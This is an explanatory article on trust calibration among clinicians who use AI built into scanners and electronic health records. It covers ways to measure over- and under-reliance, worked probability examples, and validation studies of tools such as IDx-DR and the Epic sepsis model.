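# Trust calibration in clinicians who use AI built into medical devices and health records

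## What is calibrated trust, and where is AI built into clinical tools?

Trust calibration is the match between a clinician's trust in a tool and the tool's actual accuracy in the setting where she uses it. If she trusts it too much, she will accept its mistakes, and if she trusts it too little, she will reject good advice. Researchers first studied this problem in people who supervise machines, such as pilots and plant operators. It now matters in medicine because AI is built into equipment that doctors and nurses already use: scanners, the software radiologists use to read images, and the electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, results and orders. A clinician does not deliberately open this built-in AI, as she would a chatbot, and she may not know it is there.

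On an ordinary day, a hypothetical physician at an American hospital arrives at seven and opens her patient list, which shows each patient's computed risk of getting worse. The first chart opens with a summary of the night written by a language model (software that generates text, the technology behind ChatGPT). This patient had a CT scan at five. The scanner used a low dose of radiation, and a neural network cleaned up the grainy image. Another program detected a possible clot in the lung and moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's list, so the report is already in. In her afternoon clinic, a microphone picks up the conversation, and software drafts a note and two orders for her to sign by the end of the visit. Between visits, she answers patients' messages, starting from software-generated drafts. One man mentions an appointment about a spot on his lung, which software booked without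 her after finding the recommendation in an X-ray report.

If a colleague asked her that evening how much AI she had used, she would probably mention the note, the messages and perhaps the risk number, but she wouldn't think of the scan or the radiologist's list.

AI is built into clinical tools mostly for convenience. WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, says the aim is for clinicians to spend less time on the computer and more with patients. Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, told Becker's Hospital Review that embedded AI spares clinicians from switching between programs, but warned that noisy or inconsistent AI can quietly undermine their trust. More than 85 percent of the customers of Epic, the leading American vendor of health records, use its AI in some capacity, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down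 on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. That figure counts organisations, so it would presumably include a hospital that uses the AI only for billing.

### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) restates Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust in automation as the expectation that an automated agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is therefore an attitude, whereas reliance is the act of letting a tool's output determine or change a clinical decision.

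Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A doctor who distrusts AI-drafted notes may still sign them unread because the waiting room is full. Another may trust an alert but ignore it because she is already at the bedside. Badly calibrated trust can also lead to heavy reliance, as Rehman points out, so heavy use of a tool is not evidence that its users have judged it well.

Lee and See also named three bases of trust, which Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) apply to medicine in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. Performance is how accurately and robustly the tool does its task, process is whether it follows established procedures and safeguards, and purpose is whether it serves the interests of patients and staff. A clinician using built-in AI gets some sense of its performance from daily use, but only from cases where she later learns whether the tool was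 right. She usually sees very little of its process, and she may simply infer its purpose from her hospital's decision to install it.

Wong and colleagues draw calibration as a graph. The horizontal axis, which runs from 0 to 1, shows how trustworthy the system is, and the vertical axis shows how trustworthy the user thinks it is. The two are equal on the diagonal. Points above it represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust. Placing a real clinician on the graph is difficult because it requires measuring both quantities.

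In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. In clinical work, these correspond to over-reliance, which means following wrong output, and under-reliance, which means disregarding correct output. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the operator. This category fits built-in AI fairly well because clinicians seldom choose the tool. A vendor ships it and an administrator turns it on, sometimes in a hurry. J.D. Whitlock, the chief information officer of Dayton Children's in Ohio, told Becker's Hospital Review that vendors release generative AI features faster than many health systems can absorb them.

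Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own judgement. It can lead to a commission error, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow as a tumour. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, for example by overlooking a tumour the software left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to discover afterwards because there is no mark or message to review.

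Over-reliance in a single case does not prove that a clinician's trust was miscalibrated. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and nothing in the other five indicates an error. A doctor who always follows the tool will over-rely on it in those five cases, but she may still have judged its accuracy correctly. Following the tool despite detectable signs of an error would be evidence that she trusted it too much.

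One measure of a tool's accuracy is sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom it flags. Another is specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. A third is positive predictive value, the share of the tool's flags that are correct, which depends on how common the disease is as well as on the tool.

How far a clinician should trust a positive result depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to return a result without a physician reviewing the photograph. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, report 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity in its main trial. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, the software flags 87 of them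 and about 84 of the 900 who don't, so roughly half of its flags are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 have the disease, it flags 17 of them and about 91 people without it, so only about one flag in six is correct. A doctor who moved from the first clinic to the second and believed positive results as readily as before would be over-trusting them, even though the software was the same. The trial enrolled extra people likely to have the disease, as Hanhart and Zohar note, so its predictive values do not transfer directly to an ordinary clinic.

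### Trusting an algorithm, or only relying on it

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an algorithm. According to Hanhart and Zohar, Hatherley argues that nobody can. A colleague who breaks a promise he could have kept may have betrayed the people relying on him, but a bridge that collapses has not betrayed the drivers who depended on it. An algorithm is like the bridge, because it makes no commitments and cannot be held responsible. On this view, clinicians can rely on medical AI, and it may well be reliable, but trust is the wrong attitude to take towards it, so courses in calibrated trust are teaching a mistaken idea.

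Ferrario and colleagues define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while doing less to monitor and control what makes it reliable. This definition can apply even if the algorithm has no commitments. For example, a radiologist who acts on computer-generated marks but still inspects every one relies on the software without trusting it. If she stopped inspecting them but kept acting on them, she would trust it.

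Hanhart and Zohar adopt this account of trust as reliance without checking, and conclude that teaching clinicians to trust an output, however carefully, encourages the attitude the teaching should guard against. They would have clinicians trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, all of whom can answer for a failure. Clinicians should rely on the output for a particular patient without trusting it, and only as far as validation supports. Regulatory clearance and published trials do not by themselves justify relying on that patient's result.

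That last claim seems partly right but too strong. A trial cannot establish that the software classified a particular retina correctly. But doctors apply population figures to individuals with every blood test they order, and a good trial is surely some reason to give weight to a result, unless something about the patient or the image suggests that the figures don't apply. The argument is stronger about those exceptions. A radiologist's misses are scattered and come from one person's fatigue and blind spots, whereas an algorithm's misses tend to fall on whole groups of patients who were underrepresented in its training data, in every hospital that runs the same model. Clinicians who know which groups these are can tell when to check a result, which they can't do from the average accuracy alone.

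Treating relaxed checking as a fault is also impractical, because many built-in tools would save no time if clinicians had to verify every output in full. These tools are meant to let clinicians check somewhat less, and how much less should depend on how accurate the tool is.

Hanhart and Zohar allow that "calibrated trust" may be other people's term for what they call "calibrated reliance", in which case the disagreement is partly about terminology. Here, as in research on automation, trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, so a clinician can trust a tool even though it has no obligations to her. This distinction lets researchers ask about trust in a questionnaire, observe reliance in a computer log, and find out where the two differ. Hatherley's argument still holds on one point, that only people and institutions can answer for an error.

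### Five kinds of built-in AI

How well a clinician can check an output depends on the type of output. Built-in AI comes in five kinds: software that makes the image, software that marks or ranks images, risk scores and alerts, generated text, and proposed orders and agents. A single product may combine several.

Image acquisition and reconstruction are the first steps in medical imaging. A CT or MRI scanner records raw measurements, from which a computer reconstructs a picture. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, and using a weaker X-ray beam reduces the patient's radiation dose, but either can leave the picture noisy or incomplete. Newer reconstruction software uses a neural network trained on many example images to remove the noise or fill in what the scanner did not measure. Related software helps to position the patient or choose the slices to scan.

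The radiologist sees a clean image, but she does not normally see the one an older method would have made from the same measurements. She would need to compare the two to know whether the network had smoothed away a small lesion or drawn in a plausible edge. Some departments can produce both versions, and an earlier or repeat scan also helps. She would usually check a doubtful spot by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, but that check is weaker here because the same network produced those slices. The doctor who ordered the scan has even less information and may never learn that a network was used.

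Detection software marks or outlines suspicious areas on a finished image, or attaches a score, and the radiologist can compare the mark with the image beneath it. How much this helps depends on the image. In fieldwork described by Hanhart and Zohar, Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital whose AI tools regularly disagreed with them. In one department, the radiologists investigated disagreements by scrolling through adjacent slices of a chest CT, changing the contrast and looking up earlier scans. In the other two, they either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it without engagement. Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to the images, since a single X-ray of a hand gives a radiologist almost nothing more to examine. Three departments are too few to rule out other explanations, but this one is plausible. IDx-DR is the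 extreme case, because it gives a primary care clinician a referral decision and a photograph that she probably has no training to read.

Worklist triage uses the same sort of detection to change the order in which radiologists read scans. The radiologist may see a coloured flag or only the reordered list. She can check a flag against the scan once she opens it. When the software fails to flag a scan that it should have, the patient waits longer. This harm is harder to see, because nothing in the image indicates that the scan should have come first. The radiologist usually cannot see the cut-off above which a scan counts as urgent either.

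Risk scores and alerts draw on the health record instead of an image. Hundreds of American hospitals have deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees a number, a colour or a pop-up window. She can compare it with the patient's pulse, blood results and appearance, but the score is a forecast, so nothing she can check at the time will settle whether it is right. The outcome may not settle it either, because if she treats the patient and he does not deteriorate, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Clinicians often cannot see how much weight the model gave to each input, or which patients fell just below the alert threshold. Hanhart and Zohar observe that a model can also return a high probability, such as 0.94, while being systematically wrong for a certain group of patients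 or make of camera.

A newer kind of tool, related to the risk score, compares a patient with similar patients. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes one such feature, Best Care Choices for My Patient, which draws on 320 million de-identified patient records. It shows how common a diagnosis is among similar patients and how they fared on different treatments. A clinician can compare this information with guidelines and trials, but she cannot easily see why the earlier doctors chose one drug over another. If they gave the milder drug to healthier patients, that drug will look better than it is.

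Of the AI built into clinical tools, clinicians are most likely to recognise text generation as AI. Epic released AI Charting on 4 February 2026, when seven organisations had it running, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. It captures the conversation during a visit, drafts the note and queues orders. Epic reports that clinicians use its chart summaries over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Text generation is also used to draft replies to patients.

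A clinician checks an AI-drafted visit note against her memory of the visit, which is good for about an hour and worse by evening. To check a summary fully, she has to read the chart, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. She may notice invented details if they seem out of place, but omissions are harder to catch because the text reads just as smoothly without the missing fact.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, which is not a health records vendor, announced a connection between Epic's records and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version of ChatGPT for medical organisations. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes two arrangements. A clinician can open ChatGPT and draw on the patient's record, or her hospital can place ChatGPT inside the record's own screen. Only the embedded version is built-in AI in the strict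 sense. Its answers link to the supporting passages in the chart, which helps her verify what a summary contains, but she can't use those links to find something the summary left out, such as a penicillin allergy.

OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1 percent of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. In about 39 ratings, then, physicians did not judge the response safe, and even a safe summary may be incomplete. Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* (2026) points out that the announcement includes neither a full protocol nor independent clinical validation. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* instructs users to review the source record and the relevant dates before relying on a response.

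Proposed orders go a step further, because they become treatment once a physician signs them. Oracle (2026), Epic's competitor, announced on 2 February that its Clinical AI Agent would draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments from what it picks up during the visit. The software also fills in details from previous orders, the physician's list of favourites and the hospital's preferences. The physician reviews and approves the orders, and can compare them with what she remembers saying and with the patient's medication list. But a dose she spoke aloud may look the same on the screen as one the software filled in from her favourites. Oracle calls the drafts highly accurate but gives no error rate.

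How carefully a doctor needs to check a draft order depends on whether the software is recording her decision or suggesting one. If she said she wanted a potassium test, she can check the draft at a glance against what she intended. If the software proposes a test she had not mentioned, she has to think about whether the patient needs it, and a list of drafts ready for signature may not prompt her to do that.

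Agents carry out a series of steps on their own. Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, described a modest example to TechTarget: software that finds a recommendation for follow-up in a chest X-ray report, enters it in the patient's record and schedules the appointment. Early agents at two American health systems, Advocate Health and ECU Health, handle administrative tasks, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*), and its agents can perform tasks in other companies' software through a capability called Connectors (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). OpenAI's connection to Epic is more limited for now, as it can read the record but cannot change it, place orders or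 message patients.

A clinician may see only the finished result of an agent's work, such as a new appointment in the calendar. She can compare it with the report that prompted it if she knows an agent was involved, which depends on whether her hospital tracks and labels the AI it runs. The steps in between are recorded in a log, if at all. With a draft order, she relies on the tool when she signs. If an agent books the appointment before anyone has looked, she has no such decision to make, and it is the hospital that relies on the agent, because it decided to let the agent act.

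## How can calibration be measured?

A clinician relies on a tool appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. To count how often she does so, a researcher needs to know whether each output was correct and whether she followed it. Each case then falls into one of four categories: correct and followed, correct and rejected, incorrect and followed, or incorrect and rejected.

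| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Each row gives one rate. Acceptance of correct output is the share of correct outputs that the clinician follows, and acceptance of wrong output is the share of wrong outputs that she follows. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats these as the hit rate and false-alarm rate from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. A clinician with perfect discernment would score 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second. The two rates need to be read together, because a clinician who follows every output would score 100 percent on both.

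For a tool that flags problems, the table also has to include the cases it did not flag. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. The resulting omission errors leave no alert in the log, so to count them a researcher has to treat "no finding" as an output and find out whether patients nobody suspected of being ill were actually ill.

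### Questionnaires, agreement and override rates

Most researchers have used easier measures than calibration. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used participants' reports of their own trust, 17 used observed behaviour, and only 6 used a calibration measure, such as how often trust was appropriate.

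Questionnaires can make clinicians' trust look better calibrated than it is. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, for fictional patients. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations. They also rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5 percent), though the researchers counted missing responses as rejections. Without those, the share falls to 13.2 percent.

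In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation. It might be more useful to ask people for a number. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had participants estimate how many of their own answers were right and subtracted the true number. A researcher could do the same for a tool by asking a radiologist how many of its last 100 flags were correct. That would measure the calibration of her trust more directly than asking whether she finds the tool trustworthy, but it would not show what she does with a particular flag.

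Override rates are easy to collect from computer logs, but they don't show whether clinicians are overriding the incorrect outputs. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a clinician overrides 10 percent of its outputs. If she overrides only the incorrect outputs, all her decisions are correct. If she overrides outputs at random, then in every 1,000 cases she rejects about 90 correct outputs and catches only about 10 incorrect ones.

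Agreement, the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the output, has the same defect because it equals 100% minus the override rate. It is still common. Of the 18 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that measured what participants did, 8 used agreement and 7 used how often participants switched their decision.

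### What the clinician thought first

A second problem with agreement, which the four-cell table shares, is that it can suggest well-calibrated reliance when a clinician has ignored the tool. Suppose a radiologist never looks at the tool's output. She and the tool are each right in 90 percent of cases, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no finding in 1,000 cases, she will agree with 810 of the tool's 900 right outputs and 10 of its 100 wrong ones. In the table, she will seem to accept 90 percent of right outputs and only 10 percent of wrong ones, which would be an outstanding result if she had used the tool.

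To distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement, a researcher needs to know what the clinician thought before she saw the tool's output. Suppose she and the tool agree from the start in 820 of 1,000 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, because she would have given the same answer anyway. The remaining 180 cases are informative because her first answer differs from the tool's. She is wrong and the tool is right in 90 of them, and the reverse is true in the other 90. If she keeps her first answer in all 180, her reliance is zero.

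Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed recorded a decision before the AI's advice and another after it. Researchers can use these decisions to calculate relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the tool's right answer, and relative self-reliance, the share in which a person who was right keeps her answer against the tool's wrong one. These are the two rates from the table, restricted to disagreements, with the second reversed so that a higher score is better. Because of this restriction, neither measure would capture cases in which a tool agrees with a person's hasty first impression, which may stop her from looking again.

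Asking for a judgement first may also change how much people rely on the advice. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which people who had to commit to a judgement before seeing the advice over-relied on it less. If clinicians react the same way, studies that ask for a judgement first will understate over-reliance in ordinary practice, where clinicians aren't asked for one. Some built-in tools also leave no natural moment to ask. When a radiologist opens a scan at the top of her list, its position already shows that the software rated it as probably urgent.

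An alternative is to compare a group that uses the tool with a group that doesn't, as *Beyond AI advice* does for some of its data. Suppose that, on cases where the tool is right, 80 percent of unaided readers find the correct answer and 90 percent of aided readers do. The tool could have raised accuracy by 20 percentage points but raised it by 10, so the estimated acceptance of correct advice is 50 percent. The same calculation on cases where the tool is wrong gives the estimated acceptance of wrong advice. This method doesn't change clinicians' routine, but it measures groups, so it can't show which individual clinicians accept advice too readily.

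The table works less well for generated text. A doctor cannot reasonably write her own note before reading the draft, and a draft may contain thirty statements, of which she keeps twenty-eight, corrects one and overlooks one. A researcher would have to score each statement and include the facts the draft left out. Raees and Papangelis note that existing measures mostly rely on a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, and that researchers have hardly explored alternatives for generative AI.

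### Two clinicians and 1,000 cases

Knowing both rates does not make it obvious which of two clinicians is doing better. Suppose the finding is again yes-or-no, such as whether a scan shows a clot, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer. Clinician A accepts 98 percent of right outputs and 90 percent of wrong ones, while Clinician B accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 40 percent of wrong ones.

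If the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, A accepts 882 of the right outputs and rejects 10 of the 100 wrong ones, making 892 correct decisions. B accepts 810 and rejects 60, making 870. If the tool's accuracy is low enough, B makes more correct decisions than A.

| Correct decisions in 1,000 cases | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 900 | 700 |
| Clinician A | 892 | 716 |
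| Clinician B | 870 | 810 |

B is much better at telling right output from wrong, yet with the better tool she makes more mistakes than A, and both do worse than someone who accepted everything. If p is the tool's accuracy, h the acceptance of right output and f the acceptance of wrong output, the share of correct decisions is

p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Compared with A, B wrongly rejects 8 more of every 100 right outputs but catches 50 more of every 100 wrong ones. The two clinicians are therefore equally accurate overall when the tool's accuracy, p, is 0.50/0.58, or about 86 percent, and B is more accurate than A only below that level. A is more accurate than the tool alone only when the tool's accuracy is below about 83 percent. So whenever A outperforms B, following the tool every time would have been more accurate than either clinician.

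Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice is a different goal from final accuracy. If a tool is accurate enough, people can raise their accuracy by accepting more of its advice. Schoeffer makes this point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, and adds that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow it more and the other by making them follow it less. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), so there is no evidence that explanations helped them recognise errors.

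A's results also illustrate a contradiction in the usual definitions, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. With the 90 percent tool, she makes 108 mistakes, 90 of them by accepting wrong output, so a researcher reading the table would conclude that she relies on the tool too much. But she would have scored higher by accepting everything, which suggests that she relies on it too little.

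Guo and colleagues measure two losses separately. They define reliance as how often a person takes the tool's answer when it differs from her own, and compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If she follows the tool more often or less often than the ideal decision-maker would, the resulting shortfall is a reliance loss. If she follows it as often as she should but in the wrong cases, it is a discrimination loss.

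Signal detection theory similarly separates a clinician's ability to discriminate from her threshold for accepting outputs, and it allows a rough calculation for A and B. Suppose right outputs tend to seem more convincing to the clinician than wrong ones, and she accepts any output that is convincing enough to exceed her threshold. Her ability to discriminate, called d′, is z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. d′ is about 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B. B's threshold is too high for a tool that is right 90 percent of the time. If she lowered it to the best level, she would accept about 99 percent of right outputs and 75 percent of wrong ones, and make 913 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the tool alone. A could not do appreciably better than 900 at any threshold.

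So the two clinicians probably need different help. B mainly needs to know how accurate the tool is, whereas A needs help spotting its errors, such as a better display or a reason to check more carefully. In the four-cell table, B's improvement would look like over-reliance, because she would accept wrong output nearly twice as often.

These totals count every mistake equally, but mistakes in medicine rarely do equal harm. With the 90 percent tool, A accepts 90 wrong outputs and rejects 18 right ones, while B accepts 40 wrong outputs and rejects 90 right ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, B is the safer clinician despite her lower total. A missed clot seems easily that much worse than an unnecessary second look. To account for such differences, Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoff, though someone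 still has to decide what the payoffs are.

### How few errors there are to study

Over-reliance is harder to measure when a tool is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to study. A tool with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If clinicians accept 10 of them, the observed over-reliance rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20)). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 errors, and so more than 19,000 cases.

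How often clinicians accept correct output is far easier to estimate, because the same 1,000 cases contain 980 correct outputs. If clinicians accept 90 percent of those, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A hospital can therefore learn fairly quickly that its staff are dismissing good advice, while still knowing very little about how often they follow bad advice.

The margin of 22 points is also too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 20 cases were independent. If ten clinicians share the work, each sees about two errors, and one unusually trusting clinician can shift the total. Counting only cases in which the clinician first disagreed with the tool leaves even fewer. The reference answers also contain mistakes. If the experts who decide what each scan showed are wrong in 1 percent of cases, and their errors are unrelated to the tool's, about 10 of the 30 apparent tool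 errors will be the experts' mistakes. A clinician who sensibly followed the tool in those 10 cases would be wrongly recorded as over-reliant.

Experimenters make up for the shortage of AI errors by planting some, which makes the tool look worse than a real one. Hospitals can pool their routine records over a longer period to find more errors.

### A study of physicians and o3

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, show how much measured calibration depends on what a study counts. They tested two versions of o3, a language model from OpenAI. The agentic version could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it displayed these steps. The other version had those tools switched off. They also tested GPT-4o, which gave answers without displaying any reasoning. They chose o3 over newer models because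 it showed which tools it was using.

Three physicians from separate American health systems reviewed 315 cases, drawn from sources such as licensing exams, textbooks and a medical journal's image quiz. For each case, they ranked the outputs of three AI models by how willing they would be to adopt them, without knowing which model produced which output. The researchers counted an output as trusted only if it ranked first. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked whether each output contained the reference answer. Since the models could offer up to five answers, a "correct" output might include four wrong ones.

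The agentic version was right in only 34.9 percent of cases, or about 110 of the 315. Physicians ranked it first in 49 of the 205 cases in which it was wrong, which is the reported over-reliance of 23.9 percent. They did not rank it first in 5 of the cases in which it was right, which is the reported aversion of 4.6 percent. The two percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be added together or read as shares of all the cases. Those 49 cases are 16 percent of all 315, and 32 percent of the 154 outputs that physicians ranked first. A hospital that wants to know how often the answers its doctors prefer are wrong would need the 32 percent figure.

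For the version without tools, over-reliance was 27.4 percent and aversion was 52.9 percent. Yan and colleagues added the two kinds of error together and concluded that the agentic version significantly reduced them. Nearly all of the improvement was in aversion. Over-reliance differed by 3.5 points, which could easily be chance with about 200 wrong outputs for each version.

The fall in aversion is also hard to interpret, because the physicians had to rank exactly one output first in every case. If all three were wrong, one still came first and counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would not have adopted any of them. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to come lower and count as aversion, even if the physician found both excellent and only slightly preferred the one with citations. Someone ranking at random would have shown 33 percent over-reliance and 67 percent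 aversion for every model.

The physicians also didn't record their own diagnoses beforehand, so the study can't separate persuasion from agreement. They treated no patients and only chose which answer they preferred, which gives some evidence about reliance but doesn't show how often doctors follow wrong advice. One result suggests that judging a tool by its explanations can be misleading. The physicians favoured the agentic version's reasoning in 265 cases, but that version was right in only about 110, so at least about 155 of the lines of reasoning they favoured led to a wrong answer.

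### Is trust the wrong thing to measure?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration, at least as a general approach. They imagine a hiker at a fork with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly advises her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. A study of trust calibration would score this as a success, because the tool was right and she was right to believe it. But she needed to think about shelter, or about waiting, and considering whether to trust the tool did not lead her to do that.

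Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes that someone can say which outputs are correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that the options and goals are already settled. Decision theorists call such problems small worlds. In a large world, the person is still working out what they want and what they could do, and using the tool may change their views on both. Benk and Sokol think researchers often turn large-world problems into small ones so that they have something to score. They extend this criticism to Guo and colleagues, whose mathematics they think works only once the decision problem has been settled.

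Medicine includes many questions that can be checked against a reference standard and many that can't. A biopsy will usually show whether a nodule is malignant. No reference standard can settle whether a frail man of 88 should have it removed, because that depends on what he hopes for from the years he has left. A physician could have perfectly calibrated trust in the software that found the nodule and still advise him badly.

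But this is a reason to limit the measurement rather than abandon it. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined problems and say that trust is not irrelevant. Much of what built-in tools produce is well defined, such as whether a clot is present or whether a patient takes a drug. Larger decisions depend on these facts, and the 88-year-old's doctor can't advise him well if she has accepted a wrong reading of his scan. Also, the four-cell table is a count of what clinicians did, so using it requires no assumptions about their attitudes.

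The objection is more serious for outputs without a clear right answer, such as a proposed treatment, or a sepsis alert that prompts treatment and so makes it hard to know what would have happened to the patient untreated. A panel of experts can judge whether a proposed order was reasonable, but experts disagree, and a clinician who departs from the panel's judgment may know something about the patient that the panel doesn't. In such cases, reporting how often clinicians changed their plans, and why, would be more honest than classifying each change as right or wrong.

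Asking clinicians how much they trust the AI is still useful, because researchers can't tell from a log whether a nurse ignored an alert out of distrust or lack of time, and the two call for different remedies. Strong and colleagues recommend collecting trust ratings alongside observed behaviour and a comparison with the correct answer.

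## How accurate are built-in tools where they are used?

To calibrate her trust in a tool, a clinician needs to know how accurate the current version is for her patients at her hospital. She rarely has that figure. She may have the vendor's figure or know that a regulator has cleared the product, but both are based on tests with other patients, often in other hospitals and sometimes with older software. Clearance means that the regulator accepted the maker's evidence for a stated use. She can't infer from it what share of the flags on her ward are correct, because that depends on how common the condition is there, as it does with the retinal software IDx-DR.

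### One tool on two wards

If a tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity is run on 1,000 patients on a ward where 2 percent have the condition, it flags 16 of the 20 patients who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't. Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 20 percent have the condition, the same tool flags 160 of the 200 who have it and 80 of the 800 who don't.

| | Ward where 2% have the condition | Ward where 20% have it |
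|---|---|---|
| Flags that are correct | 16 of 114 (14%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who have the condition | 4 of 886 (0.5%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |

A doctor who covers both wards should therefore trust a flag much less on the first ward than on the second. The absence of a flag is good reassurance on the first ward, but on the second, about one in 19 patients without a flag has the condition.

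The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, which favors the tool. In intensive care, many patients have an abnormal pulse and abnormal blood results whatever is wrong with them, so those with the condition stand out less.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

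*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). It caught the other 843, so about 12 percent of its flags were correct. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

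Much of the gap between 0.63 and the figure from the vendor, Epic, comes from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that used Epic's figure to predict how well the model would warn its staff would still have been badly misled.

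Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of the original model. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reported the 0.47 in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They returned to Michigan Medicine with a larger set of 77,582 hospitalisations and examined when the model made its correct predictions. They evaluated the scores three times, each time excluding more of the late scores.

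| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

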